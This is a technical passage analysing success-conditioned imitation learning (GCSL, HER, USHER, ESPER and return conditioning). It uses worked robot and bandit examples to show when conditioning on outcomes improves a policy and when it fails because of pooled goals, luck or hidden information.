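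Russo illustrates the result with two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behavior policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. Of its successes, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so the new policy pulls the arms in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. The Q-values have a standard deviation of 0.005 and a mean of 0.5, so the action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the relative improvement. The best policy would always pull the second arm and succeed 50.5% of the time, so one round of conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

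Now suppose there are ten equally likely actions, one of which always works while the others never do. The mean Q-value is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the action-influence is 9. Success rises by 900%, from 0.1 to 1, in a single round. The two cases differ only in how much the choice of action mattered in the data.

The identity measures the improvement from changing one action and then returning to the old behavior. In the wet-floor example, the action-influence at the start is 0.73, so changing only the first move raises the robot's chance of success from 5.6% to 9.7%. Most of the rise to 64% comes from also improving the later moves. Russo proves that using the new policy throughout gives a relative improvement of at least I(s) from any state. Exact conditioning therefore can't lower the behavior policy's chance of reaching the chosen goal, though it may barely raise it.

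The chi-squared distance also limits increases in rare actions unusually tightly. Suppose the recorded robot took an action once in 10,000 visits. If we limited the divergence to 1, the new policy could take that action about 1% of the time. Under the same limit on KL divergence, measured from the new policy to the old, it could take it about 16% of the time. But the limit in Russo's problem isn't fixed. If the rare action were the only one that ever worked, the action-influence would be 9,999, and one round would make the policy take it every time. The policy shifts less toward the rare action when a common alternative also works fairly often.

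Russo suggests using the identity to check how much a new policy has improved without running fresh trials. The distance between the old and new policies can be computed by querying both models at the states along successful trajectories, and if they hardly differ there, the new policy has hardly improved. This assumes that the trained model is close to the exact conditioned policy, since a badly fitted network can also differ a lot from the old policy. With deterministic dynamics, Russo bounds the error from poor fitting. If the loss on successful trajectories exceeds its minimum by Δ, the success probability is off by at most √(Δ/2), so an excess of 0.02 over a whole trajectory could lower the success probability by up to 10 percentage points. Russo leaves open how well the distance works as a diagnostic in large-scale training.

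### Repeating the update for one goal

In the two-armed example, repeatedly collecting data with the improved policy and conditioning on success shifts the policy toward the better arm, but slowly. Each round multiplies each arm's probability by its success rate and rescales, so after k rounds the odds in favor of the better arm are (0.505/0.495)^k to 1. The policy pulls that arm 99% of the time once the odds reach 99 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(0.505/0.495) ≈ 229.7, or 230 exact rounds.

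In a real round of 20,000 pulls, about 10,000 succeed, and chance typically shifts the better arm's share of those successes by about 0.005, as much as the first update does. A learner that compared the two arms' success rates over 200,000 pulls would almost certainly identify the better one and could switch to it at once.

Russo left open whether repeated conditioning eventually finds the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that it does under fairly mild assumptions: finitely many states and actions, well-defined values, and a first policy with some chance of success from every state. The limit is the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, since multiplying zero by any Q-value gives zero.

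They also bound the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best success rate. For a single decision, the bound grows with log(1/ε) and is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the best and second-best success rates. A policy that pulls the better arm 99% of the time is within 0.0001 of the best success rate, and the bound guarantees that accuracy after 461 rounds, about twice as many as it actually takes. For longer problems with a discount factor, they prove a weaker bound that grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent that depends on the problem.

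These results apply when the operator cares about one outcome and commands it throughout data collection. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that repeated conditioning is then an old method, reward-weighted regression, which imitates actions in proportion to the reward that followed them. They recommend it to anyone with a single goal. But GCSL trains one policy for many goals at once, and the guarantees of reward-weighted regression don't carry over to it.

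### Pooling the data of many goals

In GCSL, the data come from a policy that already responds to commands. Call it β(a | s, c), where c is the commanded goal. Relabeling discards c, so all the actions recorded in a state go into one pool, whatever the robot was trying to do at the time. The β in the Bayes formula is therefore an average:

β(a | s) = Σ_c p(c | s) β(a | s, c)

where p(c | s) is the share of visits to s in which the command was c. Eysenbach and colleagues accordingly split each round of outcome-conditioned imitation into two steps. The first averages the policies for all the commanded goals, and the second reweights that average by the Q-values for each goal. The reweighting improves the average, but the averaging can undo more than the reweighting gains.

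Suppose a single decision has two possible outcomes, X and Y. Action 1 leads to X with probability 0.8 and otherwise to Y. Action 2 leads to X with probability 0.4 and otherwise to Y. The best policy takes action 1 when commanded to reach X, which succeeds 80% of the time, and action 2 when commanded to reach Y, which succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose this policy makes 100 trips, 50 under each command. When commanded to reach X, it takes action 1 and arrives at X 40 times and at Y 10 times. When commanded to reach Y, it takes action 2 and arrives at Y 30 times and at X 20 times. After relabeling, 60 trips are examples of reaching X, and 40 of them used action 1, so the new policy for X takes action 1 only two-thirds of the time. Of the 40 examples of reaching Y, 30 used action 2, so the new policy for Y takes action 2 three-quarters of the time. Success at X falls from 0.8 to 0.667, and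 success at Y falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

One round of exact imitation made the best policy worse at both goals. A policy that ignored the command and chose between the two actions by coin toss would have produced the same relabeled record, with each action taken 50 times, so GCSL would learn the same policy from either one.

Further rounds make things worse on average. If each round trains only on the newest data, success at X keeps falling while success at Y slowly rises, and both approach 0.56. The average over the two commands falls from 0.70 to 0.583 after one round and eventually to 0.56. A policy that ignores the command altogether averages 0.50. (GCSL as Ghosh and colleagues describe it keeps its old data, which should slow this decline.)

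*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* contains an even simpler example. An agent can try to stay where it is or move to the only other state, and in the harder version each attempt works 60% of the time. Starting from the best policy, one round lowers the success rate from 60% to 52%, and later rounds leave it there, apart from sampling noise. The paper explains that repetition doesn't help because the averaged policy on the last step is the same for every goal, so only the Q-values can make the new policies differ. If each action sometimes leads to each goal, the Q-values never rule out the wrong action completely. Štrupl and Szehr (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, later analyzed how the policies and their limits depend on the transition probabilities.

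Eysenbach and colleagues expect averaging to help when different goals call for similar actions, because the model then has more data on each goal. Averaging has no effect when the trips to different goals never pass through the same states. It causes problems when trips to different goals share a state but need different actions there, which is more likely with many starting points, many goals and random dynamics.

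How the agent uses the learned probabilities also matters. In the example with X and Y, the right action is still the more probable one under each command, so a policy that always took the most probable action would recover the full success rates of 80% and 60%. It would also solve Russo's two-armed problem in one round. But this remedy fails if the operator commands one goal much more often than the other. If nine commands in ten are for X, 90% of the pooled actions are action 1. Three-quarters of the trips that end at Y then used action 1, even though action 2 is three times as likely to lead there. Always taking the most probable action then means taking action 1 under both commands, and success at Y drops to 20%. Sampling from the learned probabilities succeeds at Y 30% of the time.

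Eysenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in a small navigation task with two goals, one commanded nine times as often as the other. They computed each update exactly, so there was no sampling error. The policy became nearly optimal for the frequent goal but not for the rare one, because the averaged policy mostly headed for the frequent goal.

Their analysis also suggests that an operator should avoid commanding outcomes that nobody wants, because every commanded goal adds its policy to the average. A separate choice is whether to relabel mediocre outcomes as successes. In a test on a one-dimensional grid, the researchers trained policies to go far left or far right. Counting only the outermost squares as successes gave better policies when data were plentiful, but worse ones when data were scarce, because most trips went unused.

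### Better than which policy?

Russo proves that conditioning on success can't lower performance, while Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it can. Both are right, because they compare the new policy with different old ones:

| Policy | Success at X | Success at Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, used to collect the data | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average of that policy over both commands | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Policy after one round of imitation | 0.667 | 0.50 |

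Russo compares the new policy with the average in the second row, and the new policy is better at both goals. His identity gives the exact size of the gain. For X, the Q-values have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the relative improvement is (0.2/0.6)² = 1/9, which raises 0.6 to 0.667. For Y, it is (0.2/0.4)² = 1/4, which raises 0.4 to 0.5. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the new policy is at least as good as the average, but they call this an apples-to-oranges comparison because the average doesn't depend on which goal the operator wants. Their objection concerns the first row.

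The comparison that matters depends on where the data came from. If the data is a fixed record of a robot wandering randomly without commands, the average is the behavior policy, and Russo's guarantee is the relevant one. GCSL repeatedly replaces a policy that already follows commands, so its operator wants to know whether each new policy follows them better than the last.

On longer trips, the robot's first move gives information about its command, and therefore about what it will do next. An action may then look good in the pooled record partly because robots that took it were usually sent to g and kept heading there. Russo's analysis assumes that the recorded actions depend only on the state, so it can cover data from a mixture of policies only if the state includes the history of the trip so far.

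### Removing the averaging step

Eysenbach and colleagues propose *normalized* outcome-conditioned imitation. Besides the usual policy π(a | s, g), it trains a second policy π_N(a | s) on the same data without a goal input, using ordinary behavior cloning. The second policy learns the pooled average. By the Bayes formula, the ratio π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s) is proportional to the Q-value, so the method gets relative Q-values from two imitation models without training a value function. It then uses them to reweight the policy that the agent followed under the command g, rather than the average:

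new π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) × π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

In the example, this does not change the best policy, because an action with probability 0 under a command keeps probability 0 and the other keeps probability 1. If the policy starts as a coin toss, the first round gives the same 0.667 and 0.5 as before, the second gives 0.72 and 0.56, and further rounds approach 0.8 and 0.6.

When the robot makes only one decision, this correction is exact. On longer trips, the ratio gives Q-values that assume the robot then follows the pooled behavior instead of continuing to pursue g. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues therefore also discard any relabeled trajectory whose probability under the achieved goal's policy differs from its probability under the commanded goal's policy by more than a fraction ε. The final policy then falls short of the best one by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², where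 the best possible value is at most 1. With γ = 0.98 this bound is 4,900ε, so ε must be below about 0.0002 for the bound to be informative. Such a strict filter would discard almost all data relabeled between goals that need different actions.

In the main experiments the researchers used no filter at all. A separate test on the four-rooms task showed that filtering didn't hurt performance.

On the original benchmark tasks introduced by Ghosh and colleagues, the normalized method's median improvement over GCSL was only 3%. The comparison used five random seeds and the better way of choosing actions for each method. GCSL did better when it sampled from its probabilities, and the normalized method did better when it took the most probable action.

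They then made the data deliberately lopsided in two different ways, with both methods sampling their actions:

- For *skewed actions*, they took a trained GCSL policy and recorded its preferred action only 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time they recorded one of the remaining actions at random. Both methods trained on this fixed dataset, and the median improvement from normalization was 149%.
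- For *skewed goals*, the agents collected their own data, but with commands from a narrower set. The door task, for instance, used only half the range of angles, and the pushing task always required the hand and the puck to end up in the same place. The researchers tested the policies on the same narrower set. The median improvement was 62%.

The first result probably comes more from habits in the old data than from conflicting goals. When good actions are rare in the data, β gives them little weight, and dividing by π_N removes some of that penalty. The second result shows that the problem can also appear when an agent collects its own data. The 3% on the original tasks, where Ghosh and colleagues spread their commands evenly over the reachable configurations, helps explain why GCSL had looked so strong. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that existing benchmarks are accidentally easy for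 this reason, and that real problems may not be.

### What GCSL's lower bound leaves open

Ghosh and colleagues prove that GCSL raises a lower bound on the probability of reaching commanded goals. This is compatible with these failures, because a lower bound can rise while the quantity above it falls. That happens, for example, if the policy for X and Y takes the right action 99% of the time instead of always, which keeps every logarithm finite. This policy has an average success rate of 0.696 and scores −1.39 on GCSL's imitation objective, J_GCSL. One exact round of imitation raises the objective to −0.61 and lowers the success rate to 0.583.

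The harm comes from the step in the proof that adds the relabeled failures. Imitating only the trips that reached their commanded goals would be sound. Russo shows that, starting from the behavior policy, one small gradient step on successful trajectories points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic method for raising the probability of success directly. In the example, nearly all the trips that succeeded under the command X used action 1, so imitating them alone would preserve the correct policy. Relabeling adds trips meant for Y that ended at X, nearly all of which used action 2. This keeps the lower bound valid but changes which policy maximizes it.

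Neither condition that would tighten the bound holds here, because the best policy misses 30% of the time and GCSL learns the wrong action for X from its misses under the command Y. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a round of GCSL improves the policy, or that repeated rounds approach the best policy.

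## Determinism and success by luck

In the example with X and Y, either action could lead to either outcome, so some of the trips that GCSL imitated had succeeded by luck. Trips can't succeed this way when each action in each state has only one possible result. Exact imitation then reaches every goal that the record covers, however badly the recorded robot behaved.

### The deterministic guarantee

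Suppose the model matches the recorded action frequencies exactly and takes the number of steps left as an input. Suppose also that the recorded robot sometimes got from s to g in exactly h steps. On a dry floor, a robot that follows π(a | s, g, h) and lowers h by one after each move will then reach g with certainty. We can prove this by induction on h.

With one step left, the policy only takes actions that the recorded robot took in s just before reaching g. On a dry floor, each of these actions always leads from s to g, so the policy reaches g whichever one it picks.

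Assume the claim holds for h − 1 steps, and suppose the policy is in square s with h steps left to reach g. If it gives positive probability to action a, at least one recorded trip took a in s and was on g exactly h steps later. Let s′ be the next square on that trip. Because the dynamics are deterministic, taking a in s always leads to s′. The record contains a trip from s′ to g in h − 1 steps, so by assumption the policy completes the rest of the journey with certainty.

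The argument depends only on whether a probability is above zero. By the Bayes formula, the policy still favors the recorded robot's habitual actions, but it now chooses only among actions that work. The argument also doesn't depend on why the recorded robot took an action, so GCSL can pool data from many commands without lowering its success rate, although the same pooling ruined the best policy in the example with X and Y.

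Ghosh and colleagues' stronger guarantee for GCSL builds on this result. It assumes deterministic dynamics and a data-collection policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the trained policy's action probabilities are within ε of exact imitation in total variation distance, for every state, goal and horizon, then its success rate is less than εT below the best possible. Ghosh and colleagues assert that exact imitation is optimal here, which the induction proves, and use their proof to bound the error. At each step the trained policy chooses differently from the exact one with probability at most ε, so over T steps the two choose differently at least once with probability at most εT.

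With 50 steps and ε = 0.01, a policy that misses half its goals would still satisfy the guarantee. Also, ε is the largest error anywhere, even in states that are rare in the training data, while training reduces the average error over that data.

### Why the policy needs to know the time

Take a robot in a long corridor that moves one square left or right at random, and imitate its trips to a goal two squares to the right:

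| Steps left | Probability that the first move is to the right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.667 |

With four steps left, a successful trip has three moves to the right and one to the left. The move to the left can come at any point, so a quarter of the successful trips start with it. When the goal is two squares to the right and h steps are left, the policy goes right with probability 1/2 + 1/h. With 100 steps left, that is 51%, and an observer who saw only the first few moves would find it hard to tell the policy from the random robot it imitates. The policy still arrives on time because it becomes more direct as the steps run out. If it goes left with four steps left, it is then three squares from the goal with three steps left, and every recorded success from there goes right three times.

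Without the horizon as an input, the model averages over these cases. Suppose the training pairs lie one to six steps apart and every gap is equally common. The model learns to go right 81% of the time when the goal is two squares away and 79% of the time when it is one square away. It therefore reaches a goal two squares away in two steps only 64% of the time, though the dynamics are still deterministic.

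In this case the policy could avoid the loss by always taking the most probable action, but that doesn't work in general. Suppose the recorded robot on (1,1) drove south into the wall nine times out of ten and otherwise went east to (2,1), where it stayed. Training on pairs up to ten steps apart gives a policy that goes east toward (2,1) only 24% of the time, because most of the recorded trips there began with driving into the wall. A robot that always takes the most probable action therefore never leaves (1,1). If the policy also takes the horizon as an input, a robot following the same rule stays on (1,1) until two steps remain and then goes east.

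The deterministic guarantee therefore doesn't cover GCSL's default implementation, which combines this rule with a policy that has no horizon input. Its good results on the benchmark tasks must be partly due to data in which the agent seldom wasted time in this way.

### A bridge that sometimes fails

A river now lies between the robot and its goal. A bridge leads straight to the goal but collapses half the time, leaving the robot in the river, while a detour always works. In the recorded data, the robot took the bridge on 90% of its trips.

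Out of 100 trips, 45 reached the goal over the bridge, 10 reached it by the detour, and 45 ended in the river. A policy that imitates the 55 successes takes the bridge 82% of the time and succeeds on 59% of its trips. The recorded robot succeeded on 55%, and a robot that always takes the detour succeeds on 100%.

The induction fails at a single step. The policy chooses the bridge with positive probability, and some recorded trip crossed it and reached the goal. But the same action may instead lead to the river, from which no recorded route reaches the goal.

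Relabeling hides the problem because it turns the 45 collapses into examples of how to reach the river. The bridge never collapses in the examples of how to reach the goal. Unlimited data of this kind would leave the policy at 82%, and a larger network would only match that figure more closely. Always taking the most probable action would be worse than the behavior the robot copied, since it would then use the bridge every time and succeed on half its trips.

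New data would help if the operator kept commanding this one goal, because each round of exact conditioning halves the odds that the robot takes the bridge. Those odds start at nine to one, so the robot needs ten rounds before it chooses the detour 99% of the time. A robot that must learn from a fixed record can complete only the first round.

### Commands that don't depend on luck

The bridge fails because knowing that a trip succeeded reveals something about what the bridge did. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that this is exactly the condition that matters. They call an outcome z *consistently achievable* if the imitation policy always produces z when commanded to. With exact imitation, an outcome that occurs in the data is consistently achievable if and only if

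P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, outcome z)

for the recorded trips. In other words, conditioning on the outcome must leave the predicted transitions unchanged. For the bridge, the chance that it holds is 0.5 in the whole record and 1 among the successes, so the condition fails. In a deterministic environment both sides are always 0 or 1 and agree for every recorded move, so the condition holds for any outcome.

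The condition is sufficient because the probability of a whole trip under the commanded policy is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. The action probabilities match those in the recorded successes by construction. If the transition probabilities among those successes also match the true ones, the policy's trips have the same distribution as the recorded successes, all of which ended in z.

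Randomness is harmless if it doesn't affect the outcome. If a lift lets the robot out through either of two doors and the recorded robot always reached the goal from both, then its success gives no information about which door it used. "Consistently achievable" describes the imitation policy more than the task. A robot that takes the detour can always reach the goal across the river, yet that goal isn't consistently achievable in this sense. The theorem doesn't measure the damage when the condition fails.

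The theorem assumes a policy that sees the whole history of the trip. An earlier draft used only the current state, until other researchers found a counterexample, but Paster and colleagues report that policies without memory work well in practice. (The guarantee for reaching a state on a dry floor didn't need memory, because the current square, the goal and the steps left were enough.)

They focus mainly on policies that take a desired return as the command, and they illustrate the problem with a gambling example. An agent has three actions, and the recorded agent chose each a third of the time. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also loses on average. Of the recorded episodes that returned exactly 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. A policy commanded to get 1 copies these proportions and averages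 −0.17, although the first action would have guaranteed 1.

Paster and colleagues propose ESPER to remove the luck from the command. It sorts the recorded trips into clusters, replaces each trip's return with the average return of its cluster, and trains an imitation policy on these averages. In the river example, one cluster would contain the bridge trips, with an average of 0.5, and another would contain the detours, with an average of 1. Commanding 1 then selects the detour, because even successful bridge crossings are now labeled 0.5.

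This works only if the clusters depend on what the agent did and not on what happened to it. ESPER trains a second network to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training penalizes the clustering network when the cluster makes this prediction easier, and rewards it when the cluster helps predict the agent's actions. A cluster of "trips on which the bridge held" would make the next state much easier to predict, so training discourages it.

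The researchers compared ESPER with two other methods on three tasks with random outcomes. One was Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the earlier states and actions and a desired return. The other was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method for fixed datasets that deliberately keeps its estimates low. The best possible score on each task is 1:

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
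|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives conflicting figures for return conditioning on Connect Four. The main results table lists 0.8, but the discussion gives an average of no more than 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games, and a simpler network scored 0.24 in a separate comparison. The 0.8 is therefore probably a mistake.

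The Connect Four task has the same structure as the river. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. The agent moves first and can either guarantee a win with perfect play or stack pieces on the right and rely on the opponent failing to block. Half of the recorded games came from a player that only stacked on the right and half from a nearly perfect one, so many of the recorded wins were lucky.

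In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent scored 1 if it made a 128 tile. Return conditioning performed about as well with 5% of the five million recorded steps as with all of them, which fits the theory that the problem isn't a shortage of data. ESPER came closer to the commanded score as the data grew.

CQL's perfect score on the gamble shows that a value function can deal with luck without special clustering, because it averages over everything that followed an action, including the losses. ESPER adds this averaging to imitation, but it requires a model of the environment and an adversarial training procedure that is sensitive to its settings. The researchers tested it only with returns and doubt that an average would suit goals such as images. In a deterministic environment, ESPER's best clustering gives each trajectory its own cluster, so the method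 becomes ordinary return conditioning. It performed about as well as Decision Transformer on nine datasets of simulated locomotion.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed a related remedy in *Dichotomy of Control*. Their policy's command is a learned summary of the rest of the recorded trip. They constrain the information in the summary so that it reveals nothing about events outside the agent's control, then use a separate value estimate to choose which summary to command. They also found the counterexample to the earlier draft of the ESPER theorem.

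### Nearly deterministic environments

Real robots are seldom perfectly deterministic, but many are close, so it matters how quickly the guarantee decays as noise appears. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, answer this for policies that take a return as the command. Over H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, exact imitation satisfies

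target return − achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

on average. Here ε is the largest probability, for any state and action, that the next state or the reward differs from its usual value. The *coverage* α is a lower bound on how often the recorded agent earned the target return, whatever state it started from. The target must also fall by the reward received after each step, so that it always refers to what remains to be earned.

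The term 1/α appears because the policy imitates only the trips that hit the target. If accidents happen with probability 0.01 and one trip in two hits the target, few of the imitated trips can be accidents. If only one trip in fifty hits the target, up to half of the imitated trips can be accidents. So the policy can be misled whenever ε is not much smaller than α.

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound allows a shortfall of 1.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, it allows a shortfall of 120 when the maximum return is only 100, so it guarantees nothing. The bound on the gap to the best possible policy has the same form, with 3 in place of 2, if the operator knows which return to command. When ε is zero, α is positive and the operator commands the best achievable return, the policy is optimal.

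Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give small examples in which the bound is tight up to a constant factor. In one of them, the first action always gives a reward of 1 − ε, while the second gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. If the operator commands a return of 1, the policy always takes the second action, because the first never gives exactly 1. With ε = 0.01, the policy's average reward is 0.01, although the first action would have given 0.99. The operator can fix this by commanding a return of 0.99.

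In their next example, no command produces the best policy. A good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ε, a bad action does so with probability ε, and the reward is otherwise 0. The recorded agent took the good action with probability ε, so it took the good action and succeeded with probability ε(1 − ε), and took the bad action and succeeded with the same probability. A policy commanded to get a reward of 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, which is 1/2 − ε less than it would get by always taking the good action. Commanding 0 makes the bad action even more likely. As the noise ε goes to zero, the shortfall approaches 1/2 instead of disappearing.

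This seems to contradict Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, who prove that upside-down reinforcement learning and GCSL behave almost optimally in environments close enough to a deterministic one. The two results differ in what happens to the data as the noise shrinks. In the example, the recorded agent takes the good action less and less often, so coverage falls together with the noise and ε/α stays near one half. The convergence results concern a starting policy that doesn't get worse as the environment becomes more regular. We can see both effects by varying the noise and the data separately in the same example:

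| Noise | Good action in the data | Good action after conditioning on success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 50% |

If the recorded agent takes the good action 1% of the time, reducing the noise from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the policy's share of good actions from 50% to 91%. But at any noise level above zero, that share can still be as low as 50% if the recorded agent takes the good action rarely enough. Whether an environment is close enough to deterministic therefore also depends on the data. For example, whether a little wheel slip matters depends partly on how often the data contain the desired outcome, which can be exponentially rare on long tasks.

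Štrupl and colleagues prove that after any finite number of rounds, the success rate changes continuously as the environment moves away from a deterministic one. The policies themselves can jump from the second round onward, presumably because several actions may be equally good in the deterministic environment and a small amount of noise can change which one is chosen. For unlimited rounds, the researchers prove continuity in two special cases, one with a condition on where trips can start and one where the deterministic environment has a unique best policy.

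Their only general result is for a modified algorithm that mixes some random behavior into the policy after every round. The mixing is related to the coverage problem because it keeps every action's probability above a minimum. All of these results assume finitely many states and exact learning, so they don't account for errors from neural networks or limited data.

When an environment is already random, a small change to it can make the success rate jump. Štrupl and colleagues track the success rate along smooth paths of environments that pass through one particular random environment, and the rate appears to be discontinuous there. This needn't happen at every random environment. The researchers find jumps in the policies particularly at the boundary of the set of possible environments, where at least one transition has probability zero. Still, an operator who has tested GCSL in a simulator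 with realistic noise can't assume that a robot whose noise differs only slightly will do about as well. That assumption is much safer when the environment is nearly deterministic.

### How luck affects HER

A value function can average over good and bad luck, as CQL did on the gamble, but HER's relabeling biases that average upward. Suppose HER trains on 100 attempts to cross the bridge toward g, and 50 succeed while 50 end in the river. The original entries, all labeled g, give the correct success rate of 0.5. With k = 4, HER also stores four copies of each attempt, labeled with where the robot ended up. The successes add 200 copies labeled g, and the failures add 200 copies labeled with a square in the river. Of the 300 entries labeled g, 250 are now successes, so the estimated value of taking the bridge is 0.83 instead of 0.5. With k = 8, it is 0.9.

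The detour still has a true success rate of 1, but HER usually discounts later rewards. If the detour takes ten steps longer and γ = 0.98, its value relative to an immediate arrival is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82. The robot then chooses the bridge because its estimated value is slightly higher, although its true value is 0.5.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this *survivorship bias* and derive its size. Leaving out the policy's own goal and the time remaining, their formula for the relabeled copies is

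P(next state | s, a, label g) = P(next state | s, a) × P(label g | next state) / P(label g | s, a)

A trip gets the label g every time the bridge holds, but only half the time over all crossings. The ratio of these two rates is 2, and multiplying the 50% chance of holding by 2 gives 100%. In a deterministic environment, the next state is certain before the label is chosen, so the ratio is 1 and the bias disappears.

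The bias can be far larger. To prove that HER is biased, Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, add a "freeze" action that moves the agent to a random place and keeps it there for the rest of the episode. Suppose the robot on the 25-square grid freezes 2,500 times, 100 times under each possible command. Each goal then has 100 original entries, of which 4 are successes. With k = 4, it also has 400 relabeled copies, all successes because the robot did land on that square. The estimated success rate is 404/500, or 81%, when the true rate is 4%. Pure imitation would do better here, because it weights freezing by its real 4% chance of reaching the goal. In an experiment on a version of this task, Schramm and colleagues found that HER learned to freeze every time.

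*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* also shows that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments if every goal is reachable from every starting state. This helps explain HER's success with simulated robot arms, which are close to deterministic.

USHER, Schramm and colleagues' method, corrects the bias by weighting each transition in inverse proportion to the ratio in the formula. To compute the weights, it trains the network to estimate how likely each goal is to become a label. Weighting can't restore collapses that never appear among the copies labeled g, so USHER also labels some transitions with goals drawn at random from all possible goals. Because these goals don't depend on how the trip turned out, they add the missing collapses.

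In one test, a simulated car had to pass a traffic light. HER learned to run the red light, while USHER learned to wait. When a simulated robot had to throw a ball that the wind blew off course half the time, USHER succeeded on 75% of throws and HER on 55%. In a third test, a wheeled robot could take a shortcut that was sometimes blocked. HER kept driving into the obstacle when the shortcut was blocked, and it succeeded about half the time in simulation. USHER hit the obstacle once, then went around it, and succeeded nearly every time.

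A physical version of the robot reached its goal in six of ten trials with USHER and four of ten with HER. This difference is too small to mean much, especially since the robot only replayed action sequences from the simulation. On three robot-arm tasks without added randomness, the two methods performed about equally well, as the theory predicts. USHER needs about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

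HER is easier to repair in this respect than GCSL because it keeps its failures under the commanded goal.

### What the recorded robot knew

The only randomness in the throwing task was whether there was wind, which was fixed at the start of each episode. The task would have been deterministic for a robot that could measure the wind, but without that measurement, success depends partly on luck. The deterministic guarantee therefore holds only if the policy's input contains everything that affects the next state. Schramm and colleagues point out that USHER's correction has no guarantee when information is hidden. On this task, USHER underestimated its own reward but still beat HER. Paster and colleagues mention conversation, driving and moving through unknown places as tasks in which hidden information makes outcomes unpredictable.

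The problem is worse if the recorded robot had information that the imitator lacks. Suppose the bridge was sound on half of the days, and a human driver could see each morning whether it was. The driver took the bridge when it was sound, took the detour otherwise, and always arrived. The record contains the robot's position and actions but not the condition of the bridge. A policy trained on it takes the bridge half the time, whether or not the bridge is sound, and falls into the river on a quarter of its trips. Conditioning on success makes no difference, since every recorded trip succeeded.

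This record passes the test in the theorem on consistently achievable outcomes. The bridge held in every recorded crossing, so conditioning on the outcome changes nothing. The proof fails because it assumes that the new policy will face the same transitions as those in the record. That is true only if the recorded robot chose its actions using information that the policy also has. A value function trained on the same record would also be wrong, since it would rate the bridge as perfectly safe.

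Giving the policy a memory can add a further error. Suppose the robot can still turn back halfway across the bridge. The recorded driver never did, because the driver only stepped onto the bridge when it was sound. A policy that has stepped onto the bridge by chance treats its own step as evidence, just as the driver's step was, and continues as if it knew the bridge was sound. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the Foundations*, call such errors *delusions*. They argue that a model should treat its own past actions as interventions, which carry no information about hidden facts, and learn about those facts only from what it observes afterwards.

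Collecting new data exposes this kind of error. Once the policy drives the robot, it chooses the bridge without information about the bridge's condition, so the new record includes collapses. After one round, with the bridge and the detour each taken half the time, a third of the successful trips use the bridge. A policy that imitates those successes arrives 83% of the time, up from 75%, and from then on the bridge's hidden condition affects training in the same way as any other bad luck. GCSL collects its own data this way, but a policy trained once on a fixed record of human driving gets no data showing that the bridge can collapse.

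## Goals that were never reached in the data

The deterministic guarantee covers only goals that the recorded robot sometimes reached from the square in question, in the time available. It's tempting to call every other goal "unreachable", but that word runs together three different cases:

- The dynamics rule the goal out. No robot can get from (1,1) to (5,5) in seven steps, because the trip takes eight, and no robot can ever stand on a square that a pillar occupies.
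- The goal is possible, but no recorded trajectory reached it.
- Recorded trajectories reached the goal, but never from the robot's current state.

If other trips reached the goal, the data contains at least the end of a route, and a policy might get there by joining parts of different trips. If no trip reached it, the data contains no route to the goal.

The formula for exact imitation, βQ/V, is undefined in all three cases because Q and V are both zero. In their proof, Ghosh and colleagues assign every action the same probability in these cases by convention. A trained network still outputs action probabilities for these goals, but they depend on how it extrapolates from its training data, not on this convention.

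Suppose the record covers only the three western columns and the operator commands (5,3). A network that has learned to go east whenever the goal lies further east will probably do so here. That is correct on an open floor, but if a wall with a gap at its northern end separates the third column from the fourth, the robot will get stuck against it.

### Why the policy can't refuse

Relabeling gives every training example a goal that the trajectory went on to reach. Training therefore never includes an impossible command, such as one to go to the pillar's square, or a correct response to one. The robot also has no action for declining a command among its four.

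Action probabilities don't reliably warn an operator that a goal was rarely or never reached, because evenly spread probabilities can also mean that several moves work. From (1,1) with two steps to reach (2,2), north and east are equally good. Dividing by V also removes the most useful warning, which is how often the recorded robot reached the goal. Suppose it reached one goal on half of its trips and another on one trip in a million, and all the successful trips began with a move east. The exact policy goes east with certainty for both goals.

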